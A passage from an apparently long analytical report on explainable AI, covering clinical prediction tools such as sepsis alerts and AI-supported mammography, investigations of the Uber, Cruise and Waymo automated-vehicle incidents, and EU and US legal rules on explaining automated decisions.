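Nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and participants usually know that something is about to happen. The drivers in Wang and colleagues' study practised responding to a failure beforehand and then met six more on one route. Someone whose car has driven perfectly for a year may be looking at a phone when the car first fails.

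The volunteers also differ from the public. Koo and colleagues' students were 18 to 27. The passengers in *When2Talk* were 19 to 30, and most had never been in an automated car. Older drivers may react more slowly and find a busy display harder to read. *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) notes that most simulators rely on vision and reproduce sound and motion poorly, which makes them especially unsuitable for studying blind passengers. If a car doesn't mention a pedestrian because she is in plain view, a blind passenger won't know why it stopped.

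Researchers have started to study real robotaxi passengers. *Users' Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) examined how trust changes during a first driverless trip, and *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) asked riders whether the car had explained unexpected behaviour. To measure the effect of explanations, a company could switch them on for a random half of its rides and compare passengers' comfort, complaints and requests to stop over several months. Such a trial couldn't measure takeover performance, because robotaxi passengers don't take over the driving.

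## Explanations in daily hospital use

Some hospitals rely every day on neural networks that give staff no reasons for individual predictions. Intensive care staff say that reasons would help them trust a new alert system, but that in the long run they would care more about whether its alerts were right. The strongest evidence on patients comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which screening caught 80.5% of breast cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. The software marked suspicious areas on the images, but the trial didn't test whether the marks helped.

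### What intensive care staff say

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care. It concludes that explanations matter most when a tool is new, because they help clinicians judge whether it is likely to be useful. Once clinicians know from experience how often the tool is right, explanations matter less, especially to senior staff.

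The conclusion that the need for explanations depends on a clinician's experience is a forecast, because none of the 14 clinicians reported using an AI-driven tool at work. Eleven had used simpler decision aids, and three still charted patients on paper. Only two said that the need for explanations depends on experience, while 11 said that trust comes from repeated use and accurate predictions. To test the forecast, researchers would have to follow clinicians from their first alert through repeated use.

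The interviews also covered conflicting explanations. Participants saw a prototype that predicts up to eight hours ahead whether a patient will set off the hospital's early-warning alarm. For each of two patients, two post-hoc methods listed the three inputs that contributed most to the prediction. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm first, while the second left it out. For the other patient, both methods listed the vital sign that triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

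The disagreements didn't worry participants much, because they would examine the patient anyway. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great". This makes sense for an alert that only prompts someone to check on a patient. A wrong explanation could do more harm if the software recommended a treatment. One senior doctor would trust such a tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose.

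However, the researchers used only correct predictions, so the exercise can't show what clinicians would do if two methods gave different reasons for a false alarm, which is when disagreement might be a useful warning.

Twelve of the 14 said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. This could favour plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a model has learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, a doctor may prefer a chart that leaves asthma out.

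Ten participants wanted explanations to give them information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate, and some saw little value in being told that a long hospital stay raises a patient's risk. Seven wanted explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was or whether it might be biased.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment can save lives, so many hospitals use software to monitor patients for it. Epic Systems, which sells patient record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a form of logistic regression, but it was a black box to hospitals because it was proprietary.

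*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. About 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one case.

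The gap came largely from how Epic defined sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team ignored scores that came after clinicians had acted, since an alert is of little use by then.

The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who could read its weights might have noticed that it was partly predicting sepsis from other doctors' suspicions. But hospitals would have needed to test the model even if Epic had published the weights, because nobody could have worked out the AUC of 0.63 from them. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites results for the original model elsewhere, with AUCs ranging from 0.47, which is worse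 than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses boosted trees. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The table shows the new version's results when each health system sets the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

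| Health system | Alert threshold (0–100) | AUC | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

A score of 30 would therefore trigger an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. MetroHealth had the best AUC but more false alarms per case than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Even with the better model, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours.

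The improvement doesn't show that predicting sepsis requires a black box, because Epic also responded to criticism of the first version's methods and let each hospital adjust the new model to its own patients. A logistic regression or an additive model with the same changes might have improved as well. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, and more than 100 still used the original.

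### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built its own system, Sepsis Watch, and launched it in November 2018. An earlier warning system there had taught the team how badly alerts can fail. It had popped up more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. Sepsis Watch works differently:

1. A neural network updates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis every hour.
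2. A nurse from the rapid response team, which looks after patients who suddenly get worse, reviews the high-risk patients on a tablet.
3. The nurse phones the emergency doctor responsible for each of these patients.
4. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks whether staff complete each step.

The team behind the sepsis network made no deliberate effort to explain its output. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff et al., 2020) reports that clinical leaders were willing to give up interpretability for better performance. Sepsis has many causes, but the recommended treatment is largely the same for all of them, so knowing why the score was high would rarely have changed what the doctor did next. This argument wouldn't apply to a model that helps doctors choose between treatments.

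*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team earned the staff's trust in other ways. The team tested the network on local patients, ran it silently for three months, presented its successes and failures at staff meetings, and trained nurses one to one. A one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on drug labels, listed the network's accuracy and the situations where staff shouldn't use it. The team also stated on the sheet that the model was not interpretable.

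An independently funded anthropologist interviewed 27 people and spent more than 30 hours watching staff at work. Nurses had started to read a patient's chart before phoning the doctor so that they could answer the doctor's questions, a step nobody had planned. Doctors therefore got reasons to suspect sepsis from the nurse, though these may have differed from whatever had raised the network's score. Sendak and colleagues conclude that a clinical decision needs an explanation but a model's output doesn't, and that getting from the output to a decision takes a lot of work.

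They also found that staff at Duke may have trusted the system too much at first and then adjusted, without explanations from the model. This supports the Australian clinicians' view that trust depends on experience.

The Duke papers are weaker evidence on whether patients benefited. The system's developers wrote the papers, which describe its introduction and a plan to evaluate it but not its effect on patients. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*, a 2025 review, credits the system with better compliance with treatment guidelines, but its compliance figures are from before the launch. The review also describes a later test of the network on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system. The AUCs reported for Sepsis Watch are generally higher than those of Epic's second version, according to Wong and colleagues, but the two sets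 of AUCs come from different patients.

None of these sepsis studies compared the same alert with and without reasons. The Australian prototype shows reasons, but its developers were still planning a pilot.

### A point score for seizures

2HELPS2B is an interpretable model for intensive care that estimates a patient's risk of seizures from a short electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of brain activity. Seriously ill patients can have seizures without visible convulsions, and doctors can detect these only with an EEG. Continuous recording is expensive and takes up technicians' time. *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* points out that long monitoring of some patients can leave none for others. The 2HELPS2B score could help a hospital decide who needs longer monitoring.

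The name is a memory aid for the items in the score. For example, S stands for a history of seizures, which adds one point, and 2B stands for brief rhythmic discharges, which add two.

Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied the score to 670 routine recordings from one hospital in Taiwan. A history of seizures was the most common risk factor. Patients whose recordings contained seizures or brief rhythmic discharges were the most likely to have seizures, which supports giving these discharges extra weight. But doctors ordered more than three-quarters of the recordings because of seizures or unexplained changes in consciousness, so the results may not apply to patients who seem less likely to have seizures.

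The score is easy to add up, but most of its items require someone who can read an EEG. A doctor without that training can check the total and the patient's history, but has to trust a colleague about the brain-wave patterns. The study tested how well the score predicts seizures, but not whether seeing how it is calculated helps doctors make better decisions.

### The Swedish mammography trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial, known as MASAI, randomly assigned women either to this or to screening supported by Transpara, a commercial neural network. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. An earlier paper, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues' *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025), gives the recall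 and workload figures:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed between screenings, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones, and the lowest-grade early cancers did not increase. The trial is still strong evidence that a well-tested neural network can improve screening while cutting radiologists' reading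 by 44%.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe exactly what the software showed:

- Every mammogram got a risk score from 1 to 10, which radiologists could see from the start.
- Mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists, and all others went to one.
- For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas and give each one its own score, up to 98.
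- A separate flag identified the 1% of mammograms with the highest risk.

Radiologists first read the mammogram without the marks and then turned them on. A mark showed where to look and how suspicious the area was, but not why. It could draw attention to a small mass with spiky edges, but the radiologist had to recognise the edges as a sign of cancer.

The researchers expected the risk score to influence radiologists and designed the trial to take advantage of this. They reasoned that radiologists would look harder if they knew cancer was likely and raise fewer false alarms if they knew it was unlikely. But radiologists didn't simply follow the software. They were told to recall every woman in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 38.9% of them.

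The trial compared the full AI-supported procedure with standard reading, so it can't show how much the marks contributed. Sending the highest-risk mammograms to two radiologists may account for much of the effect. In the first 80,000 women, 85% of the cancers found in the AI group were among the 7% of mammograms with a score of 10. To isolate the effect of the marks, the researchers would have needed a third group whose radiologists saw the scores but no marks.

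Radiologists may also have got better at using the software. Screening with AI found 20% more cancers than screening without it among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists came to trust the AI as they learned which recalled women had cancer. This would fit what the Australian clinicians said about learning from experience. But subtracting the first 80,000 women leaves only 94 cancers found with AI and 59 without it, so chance could explain why the gap was larger among the later women.

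### Why observation rarely isolates an explanation

The Swedish trial at least assigned women at random, and radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read. Most hospitals introduce a system without a comparison group and change several things at once. Duke introduced phone calls, training, a full-time liaison post and a monthly oversight committee along with its new network. If the tablet had also displayed reasons for the network's predictions, nobody could have separated their effect from that of the other changes.

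A change in the number of alerts can make it hard to tell whether explanations affect how staff respond. Suppose a sepsis alert goes off 100 times a day and is right 10 times. The hospital adds a list of reasons to the alert and also raises the threshold, so that it goes off 30 times a day and is right 9 times. Nurses then respond to a larger share of the alerts. They may find the reasons convincing, or they may have noticed that alerts are now right 30% of the time instead of 10%.

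Records of who opened an explanation aren't enough to tell whether explanations help patients. Doctors are probably more likely to click on "why?" when a case is difficult, so the patients in those cases might do worse than others even if the explanations helped.

A live system can also affect the data researchers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient without an infection, the alert may count as a correct prediction. The rate of sepsis didn't change noticeably after the four health systems switched to the new version, so this effect was probably small there.

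Combining studies is difficult for similar reasons. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows*, a 2026 review, couldn't pool the results of the studies it covered because they differed too much in design, setting and outcomes. The outcomes ranged from deaths to how often staff followed alerts.

A hospital could test whether giving reasons helps by randomly assigning wards to receive the same alert with or without them, keeping the threshold and staffing the same. It could then compare how quickly patients with sepsis get antibiotics and how many patients get them unnecessarily. Assigning whole wards is better than assigning single alerts, because a doctor who learns something from the reasons in one alert may apply it to the next alert that has none.

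### What clinicians want and what changes their practice

Explanations are only part of what clinicians ask for. Nine of the 14 Australian clinicians said evidence that a tool works would affect their trust, and six said accurate predictions matter more than accurate explanations. One doctor would trust a system sooner if it had always outperformed clinicians in a hospital like their own. Another said people use the tools that take the least effort.

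The changes at Duke and in Sweden mostly affected who looked at a patient and when. At Duke, emergency doctors didn't see the software and only got a phone call from a nurse. In Sweden, the risk score determined which mammograms got a second reader. Both programmes depended on experienced staff who could reject a prediction, so a hospital that installs only the software may get worse results.

A hospital with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more from testing a model on its own patients and paying a nurse to screen the alerts than from adding explanations. The case for explanations is stronger when the reason for an alert would change the treatment, or when staff are too new to a tool to know how often it is wrong.

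## Crash investigations

Investigators used records of the driving software's intermediate outputs to determine why an Uber test car didn't brake for a pedestrian in 2018 and why a Cruise taxi dragged an injured woman along the road in 2023. The records couldn't show why Uber's safety driver was looking at her phone, or why Cruise didn't tell regulators about the dragging straight away. After its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, Waymo traced the problem to a software fault and repaired it, but more incidents followed, and federal agencies were still investigating them in November 2026.

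### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own modular driving software, with a safety driver behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, built a timeline from the car's records. It appears in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

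| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
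| 1.5 | Unknown object | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The first label came from radar and the rest from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that an unknown object would stay still and that a vehicle or bicycle would usually follow its lane. In the three seconds after the radar first detected her, someone walking at a normal pace would cover about 4 metres, roughly the width of a lane. The software kept discarding that movement, which was the best evidence that she was crossing. Uber also hadn't programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although it trained its safety drivers for that.

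At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. When avoiding a crash required more than this, the software delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the driver. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent a crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

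The timeline shows that the wrong predictions mattered more than the one-second delay, at least with Uber's braking limits in place. Under those limits, braking for t seconds reduces speed by at most ½ × 5 × t² m/s while the braking is still building up. Starting 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the car's speed by 3.6 m/s, so it would have been travelling at about 35 mph instead of 39. But if the software had predicted her path correctly 2.6 seconds before impact, the car would have had about 50 metres left and needed about 42 to stop.

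To produce this account, investigators needed both the log, which recorded the labels and predicted paths, and information from Uber about how the software handled a changed label and when it suppressed braking. Neither source fully explains why the software chose those labels. The NTSB attributes the failure to recognise a pedestrian partly to the lack of a crosswalk, but that doesn't explain why the label kept switching between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object.

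### Why nobody in the car intervened

The NTSB named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision contributing to it. The evidence for this came from other records:

| Record | Finding |
|---|---|
| Camera facing the driver | She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for about five of the last six seconds |
| Streaming records | Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip |
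| Log of the car's tablet | She wasn't using it just before the crash, although she said she was |
| Night-time checks at the site | An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react |
| Uber's documents and staff interviews | Uber had gone from two people per car to one, and supervisors rarely checked the videos |

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise one system's commands over the other's.

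An engineer fixing the software needs the first table, and a regulator deciding whether Uber should test on public roads needs the second. Correcting the rule about changed labels would prevent one kind of error, while a second person in the car, or a supervisor who watched the videos, might have prevented crashes caused by errors nobody had discovered yet.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

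On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then drove on with her stuck underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres), according to Luu's notes on a report by Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that reviewed Cruise's response. She survived with serious injuries.

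Cruise also hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, which reconstructed the crash second by second. Before the first collision, the taxi's software had detected and tracked the pedestrian correctly, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. Exponent found that the software then failed to detect where she was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position (Carrier Management, 2024).

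The second error helps explain why the taxi moved. Exponent found that the software had classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, according to Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape along the side because it clears the road, but it is extremely dangerous when a person is under the car.

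If the taxi had displayed "pulling over after a side collision", the explanation would have been faithful, since the software's side-collision label did determine the manoeuvre. It would also have been false, because the collision was at the front. To find this kind of error, investigators have to compare the software's internal labels with independent evidence, such as video or the injuries.

Cruise's conduct needed a separate inquiry. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, this was partly because it had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The company had tried to send regulators a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they received only part of it because of internet problems, according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident*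 (2024). Quinn Emanuel criticised the whole approach, arguing that even a complete video would not have relieved Cruise of its duty to tell regulators the relevant facts.

Exponent's findings agreed with Cruise's own analysis, but both presumably relied on data from Cruise's car, which weakens the confirmation. The law firm wasn't fully independent either. Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't discuss GM's. GM's part in the response therefore remained unexplained.

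### Waymo and the school buses

In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while students were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, opened an inquiry the next month. By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses and had asked the company to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

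Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to an interaction between two parts of the software. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An update in August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, so the car drove on. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November so that staying stopped for the bus took priority. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions related to the fault.

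This explanation is very useful to engineers because it identifies the change that introduced the fault and what to repair, but it is the company's own account. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for material that would let the agency judge each incident for itself. Waymo had to supply video synchronised with the car's planned paths, its predictions for other road users, and everyone's speed, along with a brief explanation of each decision. Where the video left the driving "not fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of the perception and planning software's output. The agency would need the planned paths, predictions and other intermediate outputs to check Waymo's written explanations.

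On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", which led the car to drive past the bus.

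To someone on the pavement, this would have looked just like the fault that Waymo had repaired, because in both cases a car stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. The record of the question and answer shows that a remote worker's mistake contributed this time, but not why the worker answered wrongly, what the worker could see, or why the software needed a person's answer. Changing how the car weighs blocking a bus against staying stopped wouldn't prevent a remote worker from giving a wrong answer.

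On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

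Without that total, it is hard to tell whether the repair helped. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the two months before the repair and 15 in the year after. Most of the incidents would have come after the repair, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 1.3. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Those figures would allow a fairer comparison.

The NTSB is still investigating the January incident and similar ones in Austin, including one from 25 March reported in Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The NTSB can recommend changes but can't enforce them (Education Week, 2026).

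### Replaying a crash when there are no labels to read

If an end-to-end driving model had hit Herzberg, its log might have contained only sensor data and a planned path that continued up the road. Investigators could still run the recorded data through the same software with one thing changed:

1. They could erase the bicycle and see whether the car brakes for a woman walking alone.
2. They could add a crosswalk where she crossed.
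3. They could change the lighting from night to day.

If the car brakes only when the bicycle is gone, the bicycle contributed to the crash, but this result wouldn't show how. Uber's engineers learned that their software discarded its record of an object's movements whenever the object's label changed. Correcting this could improve predictions for anything with an unstable label. Engineers who knew only that the bicycle mattered might add training examples of people pushing bicycles, and the car might still fail to brake for someone pushing a shopping trolley.

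In one of the Tempe investigation's two computer reconstructions, Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. It also tested a system that Uber had switched off, so it is evidence of what that safeguard might have prevented and does not explain why Uber's software failed.

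Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. By then Uber had changed several things, including how the software combined sensor data, remembered positions and predicted that people might cross. The rerun shows that the new version could handle this scene, but not which change let it brake in time. To find out, Uber would have had to add the changes to the old software one at a time.

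Replaying an end-to-end model would be harder in some ways. Investigators would need the exact version of the network, all its sensor data, and anything it had stored from earlier moments. Some models also use random numbers. Mayumu and colleagues found that changing only the random seed usually changed Alpamayo-R1's written reason. A single replay might therefore fail to reproduce the crash, and investigators would have to report how often the crash occurred over many runs.

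The recording may also lack data that investigators need. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but she became visible in the car's forward-camera video only about two seconds before impact. Erasing her from the earlier images might not change the output of a model that used only cameras, because those images barely showed her. Once a replayed car brakes, it is no longer where the real car was, so investigators need a simulator to generate what its sensors would have recorded next.

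Labels or a written reason from the model would help narrow the search, though investigators would still have to test whether the path depended on them. Replay is also useful for modular systems. It could help explain why Uber's lidar software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, which the log alone doesn't show.

### Selected cases and missing comparisons

Investigators study events that killed or injured someone or attracted attention, so their reports are a poor guide to how often a fault occurs. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. The software may have switched an object's label on many of those trips without anyone getting hurt. To find out whether label switches are a good warning of danger, researchers would also have to count them on uneventful trips.

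The school-bus cases also don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's schools reported thousands of illegal passes in one school year, and officials said the vast majority involved human drivers. In the January incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. Comparing the two groups would require knowing how many stopped buses each encountered.

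The three cases also don't show how much readable outputs help, because all three companies' software produced some and nobody investigated the same crash without them. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in driving software and recording the simulated crashes that result. They could give some investigators the full logs and others only the sensor data and the ability to replay it. They could then compare how many faults each group identifies and how many of its repairs work in new scenes.

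## What the law requires to be explained

None of the main EU, US or UK texts on medical AI and automated driving requires an interpretable model. In the EU, people can demand an explanation of a significant decision that a computer made alone, and the organisation responsible can't meet that demand by handing over a complex formula. US rules on medical software focus on what the clinician can check. The rules for automated cars mostly require companies to record and report data, not to explain the car's decisions to passengers or crash victims.

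### Why a formula is not enough

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

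In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide what this phrase means. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it showed her suggested very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal.

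An expert for the Austrian court thought the company should give the woman it had scored the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data counted the same. The expert also wanted the company to list scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead required a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person couldn't follow either. The company must say which of her data it used, and it can't refuse to explain a model because the model is complex. The Court suggested that, for a profile like hers, a counterfactual explanation could be enough, which would say how far different data would have changed the result.

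The case was about credit, but the rule also covers automated decisions about health. It favours interpretable models less than one might expect. The pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues built has up to 46 curves and ten two-input grids. A doctor could read them, but a hospital that sent a patient all these graphs would probably fail the Court's test. A five-line point score, or a black box with a good counterfactual explanation, would have a much better chance of passing.

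The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. A chatbot's account of a refusal wouldn't meet this requirement if it left out the main cause, even if the patient found it convincing. But the Court didn't say how an organisation should show that its explanation is faithful. A counterfactual would be the easiest kind of explanation to verify.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to a court or data-protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that EU law doesn't allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that sells a secret medical model in Europe therefore can't rely on secrecy alone to withhold an explanation.

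### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device.

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out what developers must tell an organisation that uses their system, such as a hospital. The system must be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and sometimes its performance for particular groups of people. Duke's one-page "Model Facts" sheet for its sepsis network included some of the same information. Developers must describe a system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly rule out a network that gives no reasons for individual predictions.

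Article 14 of the European Commission's text requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. The article mentions interpretation tools but sets no test of whether they work. This is a weakness, because the clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues were misled by a biased model even when heat maps revealed its bias.

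Article 86 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, gives patients a right to an explanation. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful, she can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR right to an explanation applies only when a computer decided alone, but this one also applies when a person made the final decision. The explanation may reveal less about the model, though. For example, a hospital might only have to say that the score counted for half of a patient's priority and the doctor's assessment for the other half.

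Article 86 covers only the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes triage of emergency patients, pricing of health insurance, and public bodies' decisions about who is eligible for essential services such as healthcare. It doesn't include reading mammograms, so a woman would have no right under Article 86 if a network misread her scan, even though the network is high-risk.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed Articles 13 and 14 until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act Next Level Applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that the later date covers medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, as are new copies of the same model.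 The AI Act's rules on instructions therefore wouldn't apply to a scan reader that first went on sale in 2027, even if a private clinic bought it in 2031. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030.

The omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 applies to it. But the right to an explanation probably has little effect so far, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, and the exemption for existing systems seems to cover Article 86. A patient who wants an explanation in December 2026 would be safer relying on the GDPR.

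### Software that a clinician can check

US law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this condition. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows when the FDA is likely to treat a product as a device.

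To meet the condition, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how it performed in studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected inputs

These recommendations apply however complex or secret the software is. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests what to do after a mammogram, using the patient's record and the radiologist's report. It doesn't meet the recommendations because the doctor can't tell which information it used, whether the training data resemble her patients, or which variables mattered most. Software in another example suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease, based on their age and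 how much they walk. It meets the recommendations because it explains its method, compares each patient with similar people and shows which days have missing data.

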